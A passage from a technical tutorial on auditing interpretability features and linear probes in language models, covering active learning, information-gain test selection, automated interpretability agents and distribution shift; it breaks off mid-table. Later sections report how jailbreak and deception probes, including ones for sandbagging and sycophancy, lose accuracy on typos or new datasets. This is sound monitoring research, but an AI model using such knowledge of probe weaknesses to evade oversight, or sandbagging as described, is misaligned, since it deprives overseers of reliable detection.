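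Starting from the feature's top examples is even easier but more biased. The surrogate may learn a theme that comes from the dataset, for example by recognising only neatly written questions about milligrams. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a starting set that over-represents some classes can bias the rest of the process, particularly in imbalanced data.

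Searching by embedding can find the silent messages directly. The auditor writes a few misspelled dosing questions, finds the stored messages with the most similar embeddings, and labels those. The search mostly returns the kinds of question the auditor thought of. If the embeddings come from the audited model, the search can also miss the same messages the feature misses, because the misspellings that switch the feature off may also move a message's embedding away from those of other dosing questions. Using embeddings from a different model reduces this risk, as does a keyword search that tolerates spelling errors.

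I expect it works best to take most of the first messages for labeling from an embedding search, some from each activation group, and a few at random to catch what the other methods miss. The auditor should record each message's probability of being sampled so they can correct the final figures for oversampling.

### Choosing images for many neurons at once

Neuroscientists had to choose from pools before anyone did so for network features. In 2017, Cowley, Williamson and colleagues, in *Adaptive stimulus selection for optimizing neural population responses*, presented a method called Adept, which picks images for a whole group of recorded neurons. Earlier adaptive methods had focused on one neuron at a time. Adept looks for images that produce strong responses across the group, and responses unlike those already seen. If r_s is the list of the neurons' responses to image s, the score is:

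score(s) = ‖r_s‖ + average over images j shown so far of ‖r_s − r_j‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. The responses to an unseen image are unknown, so Adept predicts both terms from images with similar embeddings, which come from an artificial image network. For the first term, the prediction is a weighted average:

‖r_s‖ ≈ Σₖ wₖ‖r_k‖, where wₖ is proportional to exp(−‖x_s − x_k‖² ÷ h²)

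The x's are the embeddings, and h sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. Adept started from five random images. Five were enough because every neuron gave a graded response to every image, so Adept didn't first have to find a rare positive response.

Cowley and colleagues first tested Adept on 200 neurons in an artificial network, using a different network for the embeddings. Adept chose 2,000 images from a pool of about 10,000, and the mean responses were 15.5% larger than for random images. They then recorded from area V4 of a macaque with 96 electrodes over seven sessions, with 450 trials each for Adept and for random choice. Adept's images produced mean responses 19.5% higher than random images did. The order of the Adept and random blocks varied between sessions, so drift in the recordings is unlikely to explain the difference.

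The surrogate predicted the V4 score fairly poorly. Its predictions had a correlation below 0.25 with the actual values, compared with about 0.5 for predictions based on the same neurons' responses on another day. To test Adept with an uninformative surrogate, Cowley and colleagues shuffled the recorded responses among the images. Adept then did no worse than random choice, but this test does not show how it would do with a surrogate that is systematically wrong.

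An auditor studying a feature in an artificial network can run all 10,000 images and sort them by activation, so Adept isn't needed to find strong activations. Its approach is more useful when each query is an intervention or a human label. Larger responses also don't necessarily lead to a better description of what the neurons detect, and the experiment didn't measure the quality of that description.

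### Searching for failures with a surrogate

Some audits need examples of failure more than an accurate surrogate. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, search for them in whole image classifiers. Their method, BayesWarp, alters existing images instead of choosing from a pool. It limits the changes to regions that strongly influence the classifier's decision, and a Gaussian process predicts how far a change u will move the classifier from its original answer towards another. The acquisition rule is the *upper confidence bound*:

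score(u) = μ(u) + κσ(u)

Here μ and σ are again the Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation, and κ controls how much the rule favours uncertain changes. Duan and colleagues set κ to 1. At each step, BayesWarp tries the best of 32 random candidates.

They tested six classifiers on three datasets, with 100 starting images per dataset and 10,000 altered versions of each image. The version of BayesWarp they used for most of their further analysis found 1.15 to 2.3 times as many failures as the best earlier method in the comparison, depending on the classifier. A "failure" here is any change in the predicted class, which isn't always a mistake, since the alteration may have changed what the image shows.

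The comparison with random search suggests a far larger gain, but there is reason to doubt it. When Duan and colleagues replaced the Bayesian search with random changes in the same regions, the number of failures fell to 5.0% of the original figure for all six classifiers. These range from a tiny digit reader to a 50-layer network for photographs, and measurements on such different systems would normally vary. The twentyfold gain therefore needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to set a budget.

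An auditor could apply the same rule to the silent messages, with μ(x) as the predicted probability that message x concerns dosing. Unlike BALD, the rule keeps picking likely dosing questions after their labels have become predictable. This suits an auditor who wants to collect missed questions, but predictable labels do little to improve the surrogate.

### When random sampling wins

Active learning doesn't reliably beat random sampling. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of its use in ecology, reports that active learning can match random selection or do worse when there are cold starts, large batches or distribution shift. Large batches can reduce its benefit because the auditor picks every message before seeing any labels, so the top 50 may be near-copies of each other. The review also cites one case where uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection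 over much of the experiment, and another where choosing for diversity alone brought no gain.

BALD rewards information about the surrogate's parameters, whether or not that information improves predictions on inputs that matter. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) describe this weakness in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. They construct an example in which the information gained grows without limit while the information about the predictions of interest shrinks to zero. In their experiments, BALD became less accurate as the pool grew, because it had more obscure inputs to pick from. They also cite work on questions about images, in which BALD failed to beat random selection until the researchers removed much of the pool. The company's 100,000 messages surely include pasted code, song lyrics and accidental key presses, so the auditor should expect the same problem.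 Bickford Smith and colleagues propose an alternative, EPIG, which scores a label by how much it improves predictions on a chosen target distribution.

The auditor can use a pilot run to check whether an adaptive rule is likely to help, without using any of the 200 human labels. They have a language model label 5,000 stored messages and treat its labels as correct. They then replay the audit many times with the adaptive rule and many times with random picks. Repetition matters because, according to the biodiversity review, reported results for random sampling differ by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings.

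The review recommends a *speedup factor* for such comparisons:

speedup factor = labels the adaptive rule needs ÷ labels random sampling needs, for the same performance

A factor of 0.5 means that the adaptive rule needs half as many labels as random sampling, and a factor of 1 means that it saves none. Performance should be measured by the quantity the audit is about, such as the error in estimated recall, and not by accuracy, which is misleading for rare concepts. If the factor is close to 1 or varies widely between runs, random sampling is the better choice because its results are easier to interpret.

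The language model's labels may be easier to predict than human labels, so the auditor should also check the early results of the real audit. Four missed dosing questions in the first thirty labels would be strong evidence that the rule works. Even if 2% of the silent messages were missed dosing questions, thirty messages chosen at random would include four or more only 0.3% of the time.

A search that finds no missed dosing questions is harder to interpret, because either the feature misses very few or the surrogate is directing the search to the wrong messages. To tell which, the auditor can write twenty misspelled dosing questions that don't activate the feature and mix them in with the other messages that don't activate it. If the acquisition rule ranks most of the twenty near the bottom, the surrogate misses the same kind of question as the feature.

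## Choosing inputs that separate rival explanations

A search for missed dosing questions assumes that the feature responds to dosing. Suppose the messages that activate it most strongly all resemble "is 400 mg of ibuprofen ok for an adult". The feature might detect questions about drug dosing, or it might detect any number followed by a unit of weight or volume. The auditor can't determine which explanation is right from more messages like these.

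The expected information gain (EIG) measures how well an input is expected to separate the explanations. Suppose the auditor thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and uses each one to predict whether the feature will fire on "add 5 ml of vanilla to the batter". The dosing explanation gives a firing probability of 0.1 and the units explanation gives 0.9. These average 0.5, so the result has an entropy of 1 bit. If the auditor knew which explanation was right, the entropy would be 0.47 bits. The EIG is the difference, 0.53 bits. For another message about 400 mg of ibuprofen, both explanations give 0.9, so the EIG is zero.

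If the feature stays off on the vanilla text, the probability of the dosing explanation rises from 50% to 90%, and a second such result raises it to 98.8%. Texts are much less useful when the predictions differ only slightly. With predictions of 0.9 and 0.7, the EIG is 0.05 bits, and the feature would have to fire on nine such texts in a row to raise the probability of one explanation to 90%.

The one use of confirming tests is to check whether the theme of the top messages is a coincidence. If it is, the feature would fire on perhaps 1% of new messages with that theme. If the auditor gives coincidence a 10% chance, the first new ibuprofen message has an EIG of 0.27 bits. Once the feature has fired on that message, another one has an EIG of only 0.004 bits.

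With more than two explanations, let wₖ be the current probability of explanation k, and pₖ(x) the firing probability that it gives for text x:

EIG(x) = H(Σₖ wₖpₖ(x)) − Σₖ wₖH(pₖ(x))

This is the BALD score with explanations in place of surrogates. The table uses invented predictions and adds a third explanation, "any question about medicines". All three explanations start out equally likely.

| Text | Dosing | Units | Medicines | EIG at the start | EIG after the feature fires on "how many of these can i take a day" |
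|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is 400 mg of ibuprofen ok for an adult" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "how many of these can i take a day" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.12 (for a similar text) |
| "add 5 ml of vanilla to the batter" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| "does ibuprofen upset your stomach" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The three contrasting texts are equally good tests at the start. After the feature fires on a question with no units in it, the probability of the units explanation falls to 5%, and the auditor should next test a question about medicines that isn't about dosing.

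### Agents that write their own test inputs

Language models are good at writing contrast cases, and researchers have built agents that use these models in a loop of guessing and testing. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on more than 2,000 small functions with known behaviour. One of the functions returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The agent chose inputs, read the outputs and revised its description. It did better than methods that describe a fixed set of inputs and outputs, but the best agent still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

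The descriptions tended to capture a function's general behaviour and miss local exceptions. Some numerical functions return noise on a stretch 5 to 20 units wide, within a test range of 256 units. If ten inputs are evenly spaced across that range, the chance that one lands in the noisy stretch is between 20% and 78%, depending on the stretch's width. A feature with absorbed cases has the same kind of local exception.

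The same group then built MAIA, an agent for studying features in vision models. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, had GPT-4V write Python programs that combined tools for fetching the 15 images that most activate a neuron, generating new images and editing existing ones. MAIA often began with the top images and then tested its guesses, for instance by comparing a bow tie on a pet with one on a child.

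On 85 artificial neurons with known functions, human judges in 73% of comparisons preferred MAIA's description to that of MILAN, which describes only the images that most activate a neuron. They preferred MAIA's description to a human expert's in 53%. MAIA did worse on average when it could use only those top images or only generated ones.

MAIA also used contrast cases to deal with misleading data. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained an image classifier on four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against its own kind of background. A neuron's top images from such data can't show whether it detects the breed or the background. MAIA experimented on 50 neurons and kept 22 that seemed to respond to the breed. On test images with the pairings changed, a classifier using those 22 neurons was 83.7% accurate, compared with 75.7% for one using 22 neurons that a standard statistical method picked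 from the same misleading data.

Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from small samples. They tried to limit the bias by letting it have the images described by a fresh copy of GPT-4V that had not seen earlier results. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses an agent of this design to label visual features. The agent tests one to three prompts or edits at a time and must reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

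For SAE features in language models, *SAGE* starts from the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly. GPT-5 proposes four explanations and writes a test text for each one. After seeing the feature's activation on that text, it accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different text. This repeats until every explanation is accepted or rejected, or the turns run out. A final step combines the accepted explanations, so one feature can have several.

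Some of the agent's tests are good contrast cases. Neuronpedia described one feature as multithreading synchronisation, especially constructs involving locks. The feature fired on locks in several programming languages but not on "He turned the lock on the door". Neuronpedia described another feature as English contractions with "n't". It did not fire on "won't" or "don't", so the agent narrowed the explanation to "can't".

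InterpAgent, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, compares texts that should activate the feature with matched controls. It scores each explanation on seven measures and uses the weakest scores to guide the next revision. If two explanations with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as responding to several things. It did this for one feature where "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" had similar support.

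*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DAFI, which includes near misses in an explanation's score. A language model writes texts that fit the explanation and *boundary prompts*, which are close in meaning but fall outside it. The input score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting texts that activate the feature and the share of boundary prompts that don't. If too few fitting texts activate the feature, the agent narrows the explanation. If too many boundary prompts activate it, the agent adds exclusions and writes harder prompts. It repeats this for up to ten rounds. The agent also describes how amplifying the feature changes the model's output.

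### Comparisons with unequal budgets

*SAGE* reports results for 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models. *Generative accuracy* is the share of texts written from an explanation that raise the feature above half its highest activation in the ten starting texts. *Predictive accuracy* is the correlation between the feature's real activations and those a language model predicts from the explanation. The table shows each measure averaged over the four layers.

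| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Over all 120 features, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59, but predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. One reason for the difference may be that generative accuracy doesn't fall when an explanation is too narrow. For the neuron that fires on pets, the explanation "dog" would score 100%, because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. Many of SAGE's explanations name an exact word or string, which makes it easy to write texts that fit. DAFI's boundary prompts can show that an explanation is too narrow, since a picture of a cat would fall just outside "dog" and still activate the neuron.

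The number of starting explanations seems to matter little. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. (The paper gives four as the setting for its main experiments but calls ten the default when it reports this test.)

None of these studies gave the comparison method the same number of queries, so they don't show that choosing inputs well helps.

| Agent | Compared with | Budget of the comparison method |
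|---|---|---|
| MAIA | MILAN's descriptions of the top images | No test queries |
| SAGE | Explanations from the same ten texts, written by the same language model | No test queries reported |
| InterpAgent | One explanation written from the top texts | No revisions, against up to four |
| DAFI | SAGE | Similar number of language model tokens |
| DAFI | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a restricted budget | About four times as many tokens |

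The gains over Neuronpedia could therefore come from having any test results at all. An agent that tested the same number of texts, either chosen at random or all written in advance, might do just as well.

The comparison between DAFI and SAGE is the closest to fair. On 100 features, DAFI averaged an input score of 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, and used slightly fewer tokens per feature (758,000 against 796,000). However, DAFI revises its explanations to raise this score, whereas SAGE was built for a different one, so the choice of measure probably explains part of the 13-point gap.

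InterpAgent's results also suggest that revision needs a capable model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the original explanation ranked first about as often as expected by chance. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, it ranked first for 37% of features, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the first revision ranked first for only 6% to 9%. GPT-4o mini's early revisions therefore probably made many explanations worse.

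DAFI offers evidence that agents can learn to test features better. It saves successful revisions as written instructions for later use. Liu and colleagues had it interpret 120 features in sequence and periodically measured its performance on a fixed set of other features. The share of this set that met all of DAFI's criteria rose from 58% to 92%, mostly during the first 20 features of the sequence, and the number of rounds per feature fell.

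### Errors in reading the evidence

An agent can run the right test and still draw the wrong conclusion. A September 2026 benchmark by Tan and colleagues exposes such errors by reversing the task. The agent receives a concept and must find the best feature for it among 131,072. Each request can contain up to 64 texts and returns either the most active features or the activations of candidates the agent names. Ten agents attempted 20 such tasks, three times each.

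The top selectivity score of 92.9 means that the best agent's features were more active on the text with the concept than on the control text in about 96% of pairs. The experts' features reached 99%. The agents were much further behind the experts in steering.

One task was to find a feature for Portuguese text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 designed a good contrast by writing a sentence in Portuguese and translating it into Spanish and English. Its candidate feature fired more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), but the agent submitted it anyway, and it had no effect in the steering test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used the same kind of contrast and submitted the feature that the experts had chosen, which fired at 26.33 on Portuguese, 1.80 on Spanish and not at all on English.

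The agent that picked a clinical-document feature for "clinical symptoms" made a similar mistake. It had seen the feature fire strongly on the patient history without symptoms, but dismissed that activation as negligible in its report. Claude Sonnet 5 often lost good candidates earlier, moving on without testing the experts' feature even though it appeared in the initial search results.

Other errors came from testing too few kinds of text. Three agents submitted features for Portuguese that did not activate on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain but did activate on an English warranty statement. The method of combining token activations can also mislead. In one English text with a vocabulary list, a single Portuguese loanword activated a feature at 5.56, while a full Portuguese sentence reached 2.96. Averaging the three largest activations, as the benchmark does, removed the problem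 for that feature.

Writing more texts doesn't seem to prevent these errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 different texts per task on average and came seventh overall, while Kimi K3 wrote 39 and came first. Across the ten agents, the rank correlation between the number of texts and the overall score is −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few agents. The benchmark didn't cap the number of queries, and the agents differ in many other ways, so these results don't show how extra queries would affect any one agent.

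An auditor can guard against misreading a result by writing down each explanation's prediction before running the test. Suppose the auditor expects a 95% chance that the feature will be more active on a Portuguese sentence than on its English translation if it is a true Portuguese feature, and a 50% chance if it is unrelated to language. Claude Opus 5's result then has a probability of 5% under the Portuguese explanation and 50% under the alternative. The odds of the Portuguese explanation therefore fall by a factor of ten, whatever they were before.

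### Choosing questions with a language model's beliefs

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of bookkeeping and uses it to choose questions. The paper tests the method on Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden animal, celebrity or thing by asking yes/no questions. Before each question, a language model lists candidates for the hidden item. The program removes those that conflict with the replies so far and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions and gives the probability of a "yes" to each question for each remaining candidate. The program calculates each question's EIG from these probabilities and asks the question with the highest EIG.

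In an example where a player tries to identify a celebrity, the question "Is this person European?" has an expected information gain (EIG) of 0.80 bits, because the possible celebrities split evenly and the answer is clear for each one. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is almost as hard to predict, but the question has an EIG of 0.01 bits, because the answer would be uncertain even if the player knew who the person was.

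Choudhury and colleagues changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table shows success rates averaged over six language models and three categories.

| How the player chose each question | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 30% |
| Prompting, with written reasoning first | 40% |
| The language model's own pick from the candidate questions | 39% |
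| Most unpredictable answer | 58% |
| Highest EIG, without removing conflicting possibilities | 27% |
| Highest EIG, the full method | 71% |

Every method could ask at most 20 questions, so the methods in this game were compared under an equal limit, which has not been done for feature agents. The full method needs far more computation per question than plain prompting, though.

The 27% is a reason for caution when using EIG with a language model. Without the filter, the models often proposed possibilities that earlier replies had ruled out, and EIG based on these possibilities did slightly worse than plain prompting. Tan and colleagues' agents likewise kept candidates that their own measurements contradicted. The 39% is also evidence that a model that can write good questions may be poor at recognising the best one.

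The gains were smaller when the hidden target was vaguer. In another test, the player had five multiple-choice questions to learn a simulated user's taste in films, then recommended ten films. EIG still improved the ratings over plain prompting. A feature explanation is more like a description of someone's taste than the name of an animal, because explanations overlap and can be partly right.

Policies trained in advance avoid most of the computation during the game. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for the EIG of its questions, as Kriz and colleagues did, and also for identifying the target soon afterwards. Training began with the second reward alone, because the model at first rarely made a specific guess. Training more than doubled the success rate of a seven-billion-parameter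 model, and playing took less than 1/25 of the computation of BED-LLM. The model also got better at gathering information in a medical diagnosis test that it hadn't seen in training.

For a model twice that size, training raised the success rate by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. On animals, BED-LLM did substantially worse with this model than plain prompting. Choudhury and colleagues saw no such drop in their own tests, so the benefit of EIG may depend on the model and on implementation details.

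### Using EIG on feature explanations

To apply this method to a feature, the auditor would replace the possible animals with explanations and the questions with texts. The language model would predict how likely the feature is to fire on each text if a given explanation were true. The method works only if these probabilities match real firing rates. In Twenty Questions, the probabilities depend mostly on general knowledge, such as whether wombats live in Europe, but for a feature they also depend on the cutoff for firing, absorption and other details that no explanation includes.

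Overconfident predictions do the most harm. Suppose the language model predicts that the feature will fire with probability 0.9 under one explanation and 0.1 under the other, but the real rates would be 0.6 and 0.4. The test then provides 0.03 bits of information instead of the expected 0.53. Two tests will both favour the wrong explanation 16% of the time, and in those cases the auditor will end up 98.8% sure of it.

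The predictive accuracy in *SAGE* doesn't show whether the probabilities are right, because a correlation can be high even if every prediction is too extreme. To check the probabilities directly, the auditor needs features they already understand well. The language model predicts how likely these features are to fire on each of a few thousand new texts, and the auditor groups the texts by predicted probability. If the features fire on only 70% of the texts with a prediction of 0.9, the auditor should treat later predictions of 0.9 as 0.7.

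The auditor shouldn't copy BED-LLM's filter unchanged. The filter removes any possibility that makes the observed reply too improbable, which is reasonable when the task is to guess an animal. But Tian and colleagues found that SAE features often fail to activate on some texts that fit their explanation. If the right explanation holds for 90% of texts and a single miss removes it, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten tests. Using Bayes' rule to lower its probability after each miss avoids this.

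The method also requires the true explanation, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. In the French example of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, all five explanations, including the original, mention technology or troubleshooting. The feature may respond to informal French on any topic. A French text about cooking would test this, but all five explanations predict that the feature will stay off, so its EIG is close to zero and the rule would never choose it.

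A high probability doesn't protect against this error, because it only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose two explanations start out equally likely, and for each of ten texts the first predicts a 0.9 chance that the feature fires and the second predicts 0.1. If the feature fires on six of the ten, the first explanation's probability rises to 98.8%. But if that explanation were true, the feature would fire on six or fewer texts only 1.3% of the time. The auditor should therefore also check how well the leading explanation predicts the results on its own, and write new explanations if it predicts them poorly.

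It also helps to use some queries on texts that no explanation suggested. These can be picked at random from the messages in the pool on which the feature fires weakly. DAFI finds others by inserting every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary into a short template such as "The …" and checking which ones activate the feature. In Liu and colleagues' examples, this found triggers that were absent from the available example texts.

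Even when both conditions hold, calculating the EIG may take more effort than it saves. With four explanations and 50 candidate texts, the language model has to make 200 predictions to choose one text. Running all 50 texts through the audited model takes 50 forward passes and gives the actual activations. For questions about what activates the dosing feature, the auditor can have a language model write contrast texts for each pair of explanations, run them all through the audited model, and update each explanation's probability.

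Choosing by EIG makes more sense for interventions, where each result requires generated answers and several ratings. The auditor can't infer a feature's effect from what activates it. Liu and colleagues had good descriptions of both for 215 features, and the two differed in meaning for 71% of them. One feature fires on "tourism", but amplifying it promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Amplifying the dosing feature might make the chatbot either state doses or recommend seeing a doctor. A prompt such as "tell me about ibuprofen" separates these possibilities, whereas "how much ibuprofen is safe" may produce both kinds of answer without any intervention.

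## Designing for inputs that differ from the test pool

An audit that is accurate for the stored messages can still mislead the company, because the feature will have to work on messages from the phone app. Those will contain more typing errors and perhaps kinds of text that are rare in the pool. How much the audit misleads depends on how far the target distribution is from the pool, and an auditor can quantify that distance.

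### Measuring the shift

Let P(x) be the share of the pool made up of inputs like x, and Q(x) the same share in the target distribution. Their ratio is the importance weight, w(x) = Q(x) ÷ P(x), so an input with a weight of 3 is three times as common in the target as in the pool. The *chi-squared divergence* measures how much the weights vary:

χ² = average over the pool of (w(x) − 1)²

If the two distributions are the same, every weight is 1 and χ² is zero. The weights always average 1 over the pool, so χ² is their variance.

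Suppose 10% of the dosing questions in the pool contain typing errors, compared with 31% of those from the app, and nothing else differs. Questions with typing errors then have a weight of 3.1 and the others a weight of 0.77, which gives a χ² of about 0.5.

An auditor can use the weights to correct the pool's results. If yᵢ is the result of query i, the corrected mean is Σwᵢyᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ. When every result has the same variance σ², the variance of this mean is σ²Σwᵢ² ÷ (Σwᵢ)². For n random queries from the pool, Σwᵢ is about n and Σwᵢ² is about n(1 + χ²), since the average square of the weights is their variance plus their squared mean. The variance is therefore about σ²(1 + χ²) ÷ n, which is what a smaller random sample from the target would give:

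effective queries ≈ n ÷ (1 + χ²)

At χ² = 0.5, 300 queries count as 200 from the target. The true figure can be lower if the failures are among the heavily weighted inputs. A dosing question fails if the feature stays off. If 20% of misspelled questions fail and no others do, the 300 queries include only about 30 questions that could fail, and the 300 count as about 100 queries from the target.

The same number also limits how wrong the uncorrected figure can be. Let f(x) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with mean μ over the pool. The difference between the target's mean and the pool's is the average over the pool of (w(x) − 1)(f(x) − μ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of the two variances:

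|target mean − pool mean| ≤ √(χ² × variance of f over the pool)

With a failure rate of 2%, f has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. At χ² = 0.5, the rate can move by at most √0.0098, or 9.9 percentage points, so it could be as high as about 12% in the target. It reaches that limit if the failing questions are six times as common there.

An auditor who knows what is changing can use a much tighter limit. If only the share of misspelled questions changes, the worst case is that every failure in the pool is a misspelled question, and the failure rate then rises in proportion to that share. The table starts from a pool of 300 queries, of which 2% fail and 10% are misspelled.

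| Misspelled questions in the target | χ² | Effective queries | Highest failure rate, any shift with this χ² | Highest failure rate, if only the misspelled share changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 270 | 7% | 4% |
| 31% | 0.5 | 200 | 12% | 6% |
| 40% | 1 | 150 | 16% | 8% |
| 70% | 4 | 60 | 30% | 14% |

A χ² up to about 0.5 is a reasonable meaning for "modest". Beyond 1, reweighting throws away more than half of the queries.

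To estimate the weights, the auditor needs some unlabelled messages from the target, perhaps from a trial of the app. They can train a classifier on equal numbers of pool and target messages. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that message x comes from the target, then w(x) = c(x) ÷ (1 − c(x)). The classifier's inputs should be limited to properties that could plausibly affect the feature. Otherwise, if "sent from my phone" ended every target message but no pool message, the classifier could separate the two sets perfectly, which would make χ² enormous. Leaving out a property that does matter makes χ² too small, so the shift looks safer than it is.

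If the target contains something the pool lacks entirely, such as forwarded pharmacy emails, χ² is infinite. Reweighting can't help in that case, so the auditor has to test some of those emails.

### What a few typing errors do to a probe

χ² describes the inputs and contains no information about the detector. For that, the auditor has to change the inputs and measure again, as David and colleagues did with linear probes. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to tell malicious messages, such as jailbreak attempts, from harmless ones, using 168,440 messages from 29 datasets. It read the model's activations at the last token of the message. They then edited the test messages the way a hurried typist might, with a neighbouring key in the last word and in an earlier one, a capital letter too soon, and small changes to the final punctuation. The edits came to 3.3 characters per message on average.

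| Measure | Clean messages | Edited messages |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Detection with 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| AUC | 99.80% | 99.25% |

The probe's AUC, the chance that a random malicious message scores higher than a random harmless one, fell by only 0.55 points, but at a 1% false-positive rate the share of malicious messages it missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. The 14.6% already reflects a new cutoff, chosen to keep false positives at 1% on the edited messages. A safety check has to run at a low false-positive rate, so an auditor should measure robustness at the cutoff the company will use.

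To check that the edits preserved the request, they had a language model compare the responses. It rated the request as still understood in at least 96% of cases for each tested model and type of message.

For the last-token probe, the position of typing errors mattered more than their number. A single wrong letter rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56°, but within about ten tokens the effect fell below 15% of its original size. When David and colleagues put a typing error in every second word, the probe lost 6.9 points of detection, compared with 12.0 points for about three edits placed mostly near the end. Probes that use the whole message lost at most half a point to the few edits, but one of them, which averages over all the tokens, lost 16.8 points when every second word had an error.

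This complicates the dosing audit, because a message's breaking point (the number of errors at which the feature turns off) may depend on where the auditor puts the errors. A feature's activation pooled over a whole message probably depends less on the last word than this probe did, but nobody has run the same test on SAE features.

Training on edited messages raised detection on the edited test messages to 93.8%. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after each message and reading the activation at the end of that text worked better, raising detection to 98.7%.

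Changing the source of the messages reduced performance far more than typing errors did. David and colleagues left out each dataset in turn, trained on the other 28 and tested on the one left out. The last-token probe's accuracy fell from over 99% to 77.5%. On the seven datasets that contained both kinds of message, its AUC averaged 0.81, and it detected only 38.9% of malicious messages at 1% false positives. Accuracy ranged from 97.5% on one of these datasets to 21.7% on another. In ordinary cross-validation, the AUC had varied by only about 0.01 points between splits, because all the datasets were mixed before splitting and the probe was tested on sources it had already seen.

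When they added the typing errors to the held-out datasets, average detection fell by a further 3.5 points. This drop was smaller than the original 12 points mainly because the probe was already failing on some of the datasets, so detection there couldn't fall much further. On the datasets where the probe still worked well, the errors reduced detection by about as much as before. The drops from two shifts therefore can't simply be added together, and an auditor who expects both should test some inputs that combine them.

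### How deception probes transfer

Deception probes can also fail on inputs that differ from their training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's responses in role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.61 on one about sandbagging, in which the model deliberately performs badly on a test. A probe trained on the sandbagging data reached 0.87, and those trained on the insider-trading data reached about 0.94 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception in these datasets, but the probe trained on role-playing had learned a direction that didn't carry over well.

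The researchers found that labelled examples from the target can show which parts of the activations to trust. They split the activations into the 100 directions along which they varied most, then used about four-fifths of the labelled target data to select between 8 and 15 directions on average. A probe trained on role-playing data using only those directions did nearly as well as one trained on the target. To select directions without target labels, the researchers had a language model guess from example texts which ones were general. This closed 78% of the gap on one insider-trading dataset but only 25% on sandbagging, which suggests that such guesses can't fully replace test results from the target.

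*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets. A standard probe had a mean AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, which is optimistic because the choice was based on the test data. Probes trained on the same dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. On one set of questions about known facts, the standard probe's AUC was 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

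Across 2,000 probes trained on different data, the instructions telling the model to be honest or deceptive explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the set of facts it discussed explained only 2.5%. An auditor who tested such a probe on many topics but only one style of instruction would have varied the less important factor. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception they fear and choose a probe for it. The equivalent for a feature audit is to name the target distribution before choosing any inputs.

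Test datasets can be less varied than their number suggests. In Mahadik and Skapars (2026), *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) transferred well within two clusters of datasets but poorly between them. Testing within only one cluster would have missed the poor transfer, even with several datasets. However, three of the five sycophancy datasets came from the same benchmark, so the clusters may partly reflect how the datasets were built. Each test set also had only 22 to 40 examples.

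### Scoring queries by what they teach about the target

If the auditor has unlabelled messages from the target, the acquisition rule can use them directly. BALD can't make use of them, but EPIG, the alternative from Bickford Smith and colleagues, can. Short for *expected predictive information gain*, it measures how much the label y of a candidate x is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label y* of a random target message x*:

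EPIG(x) = average over target messages x* of [H(y*) − E_y H(y* given y)]

Suppose the surrogate is a committee of four classifiers and the target contains the message "amoxicilin dose for todler". The classifiers assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 that the message concerns dosing, because only the first two recognise misspelled drug names. The auditor is considering two messages to label.

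| Candidate | Members' probabilities of "dosing" | BALD (bits) | EPIG for this target message (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
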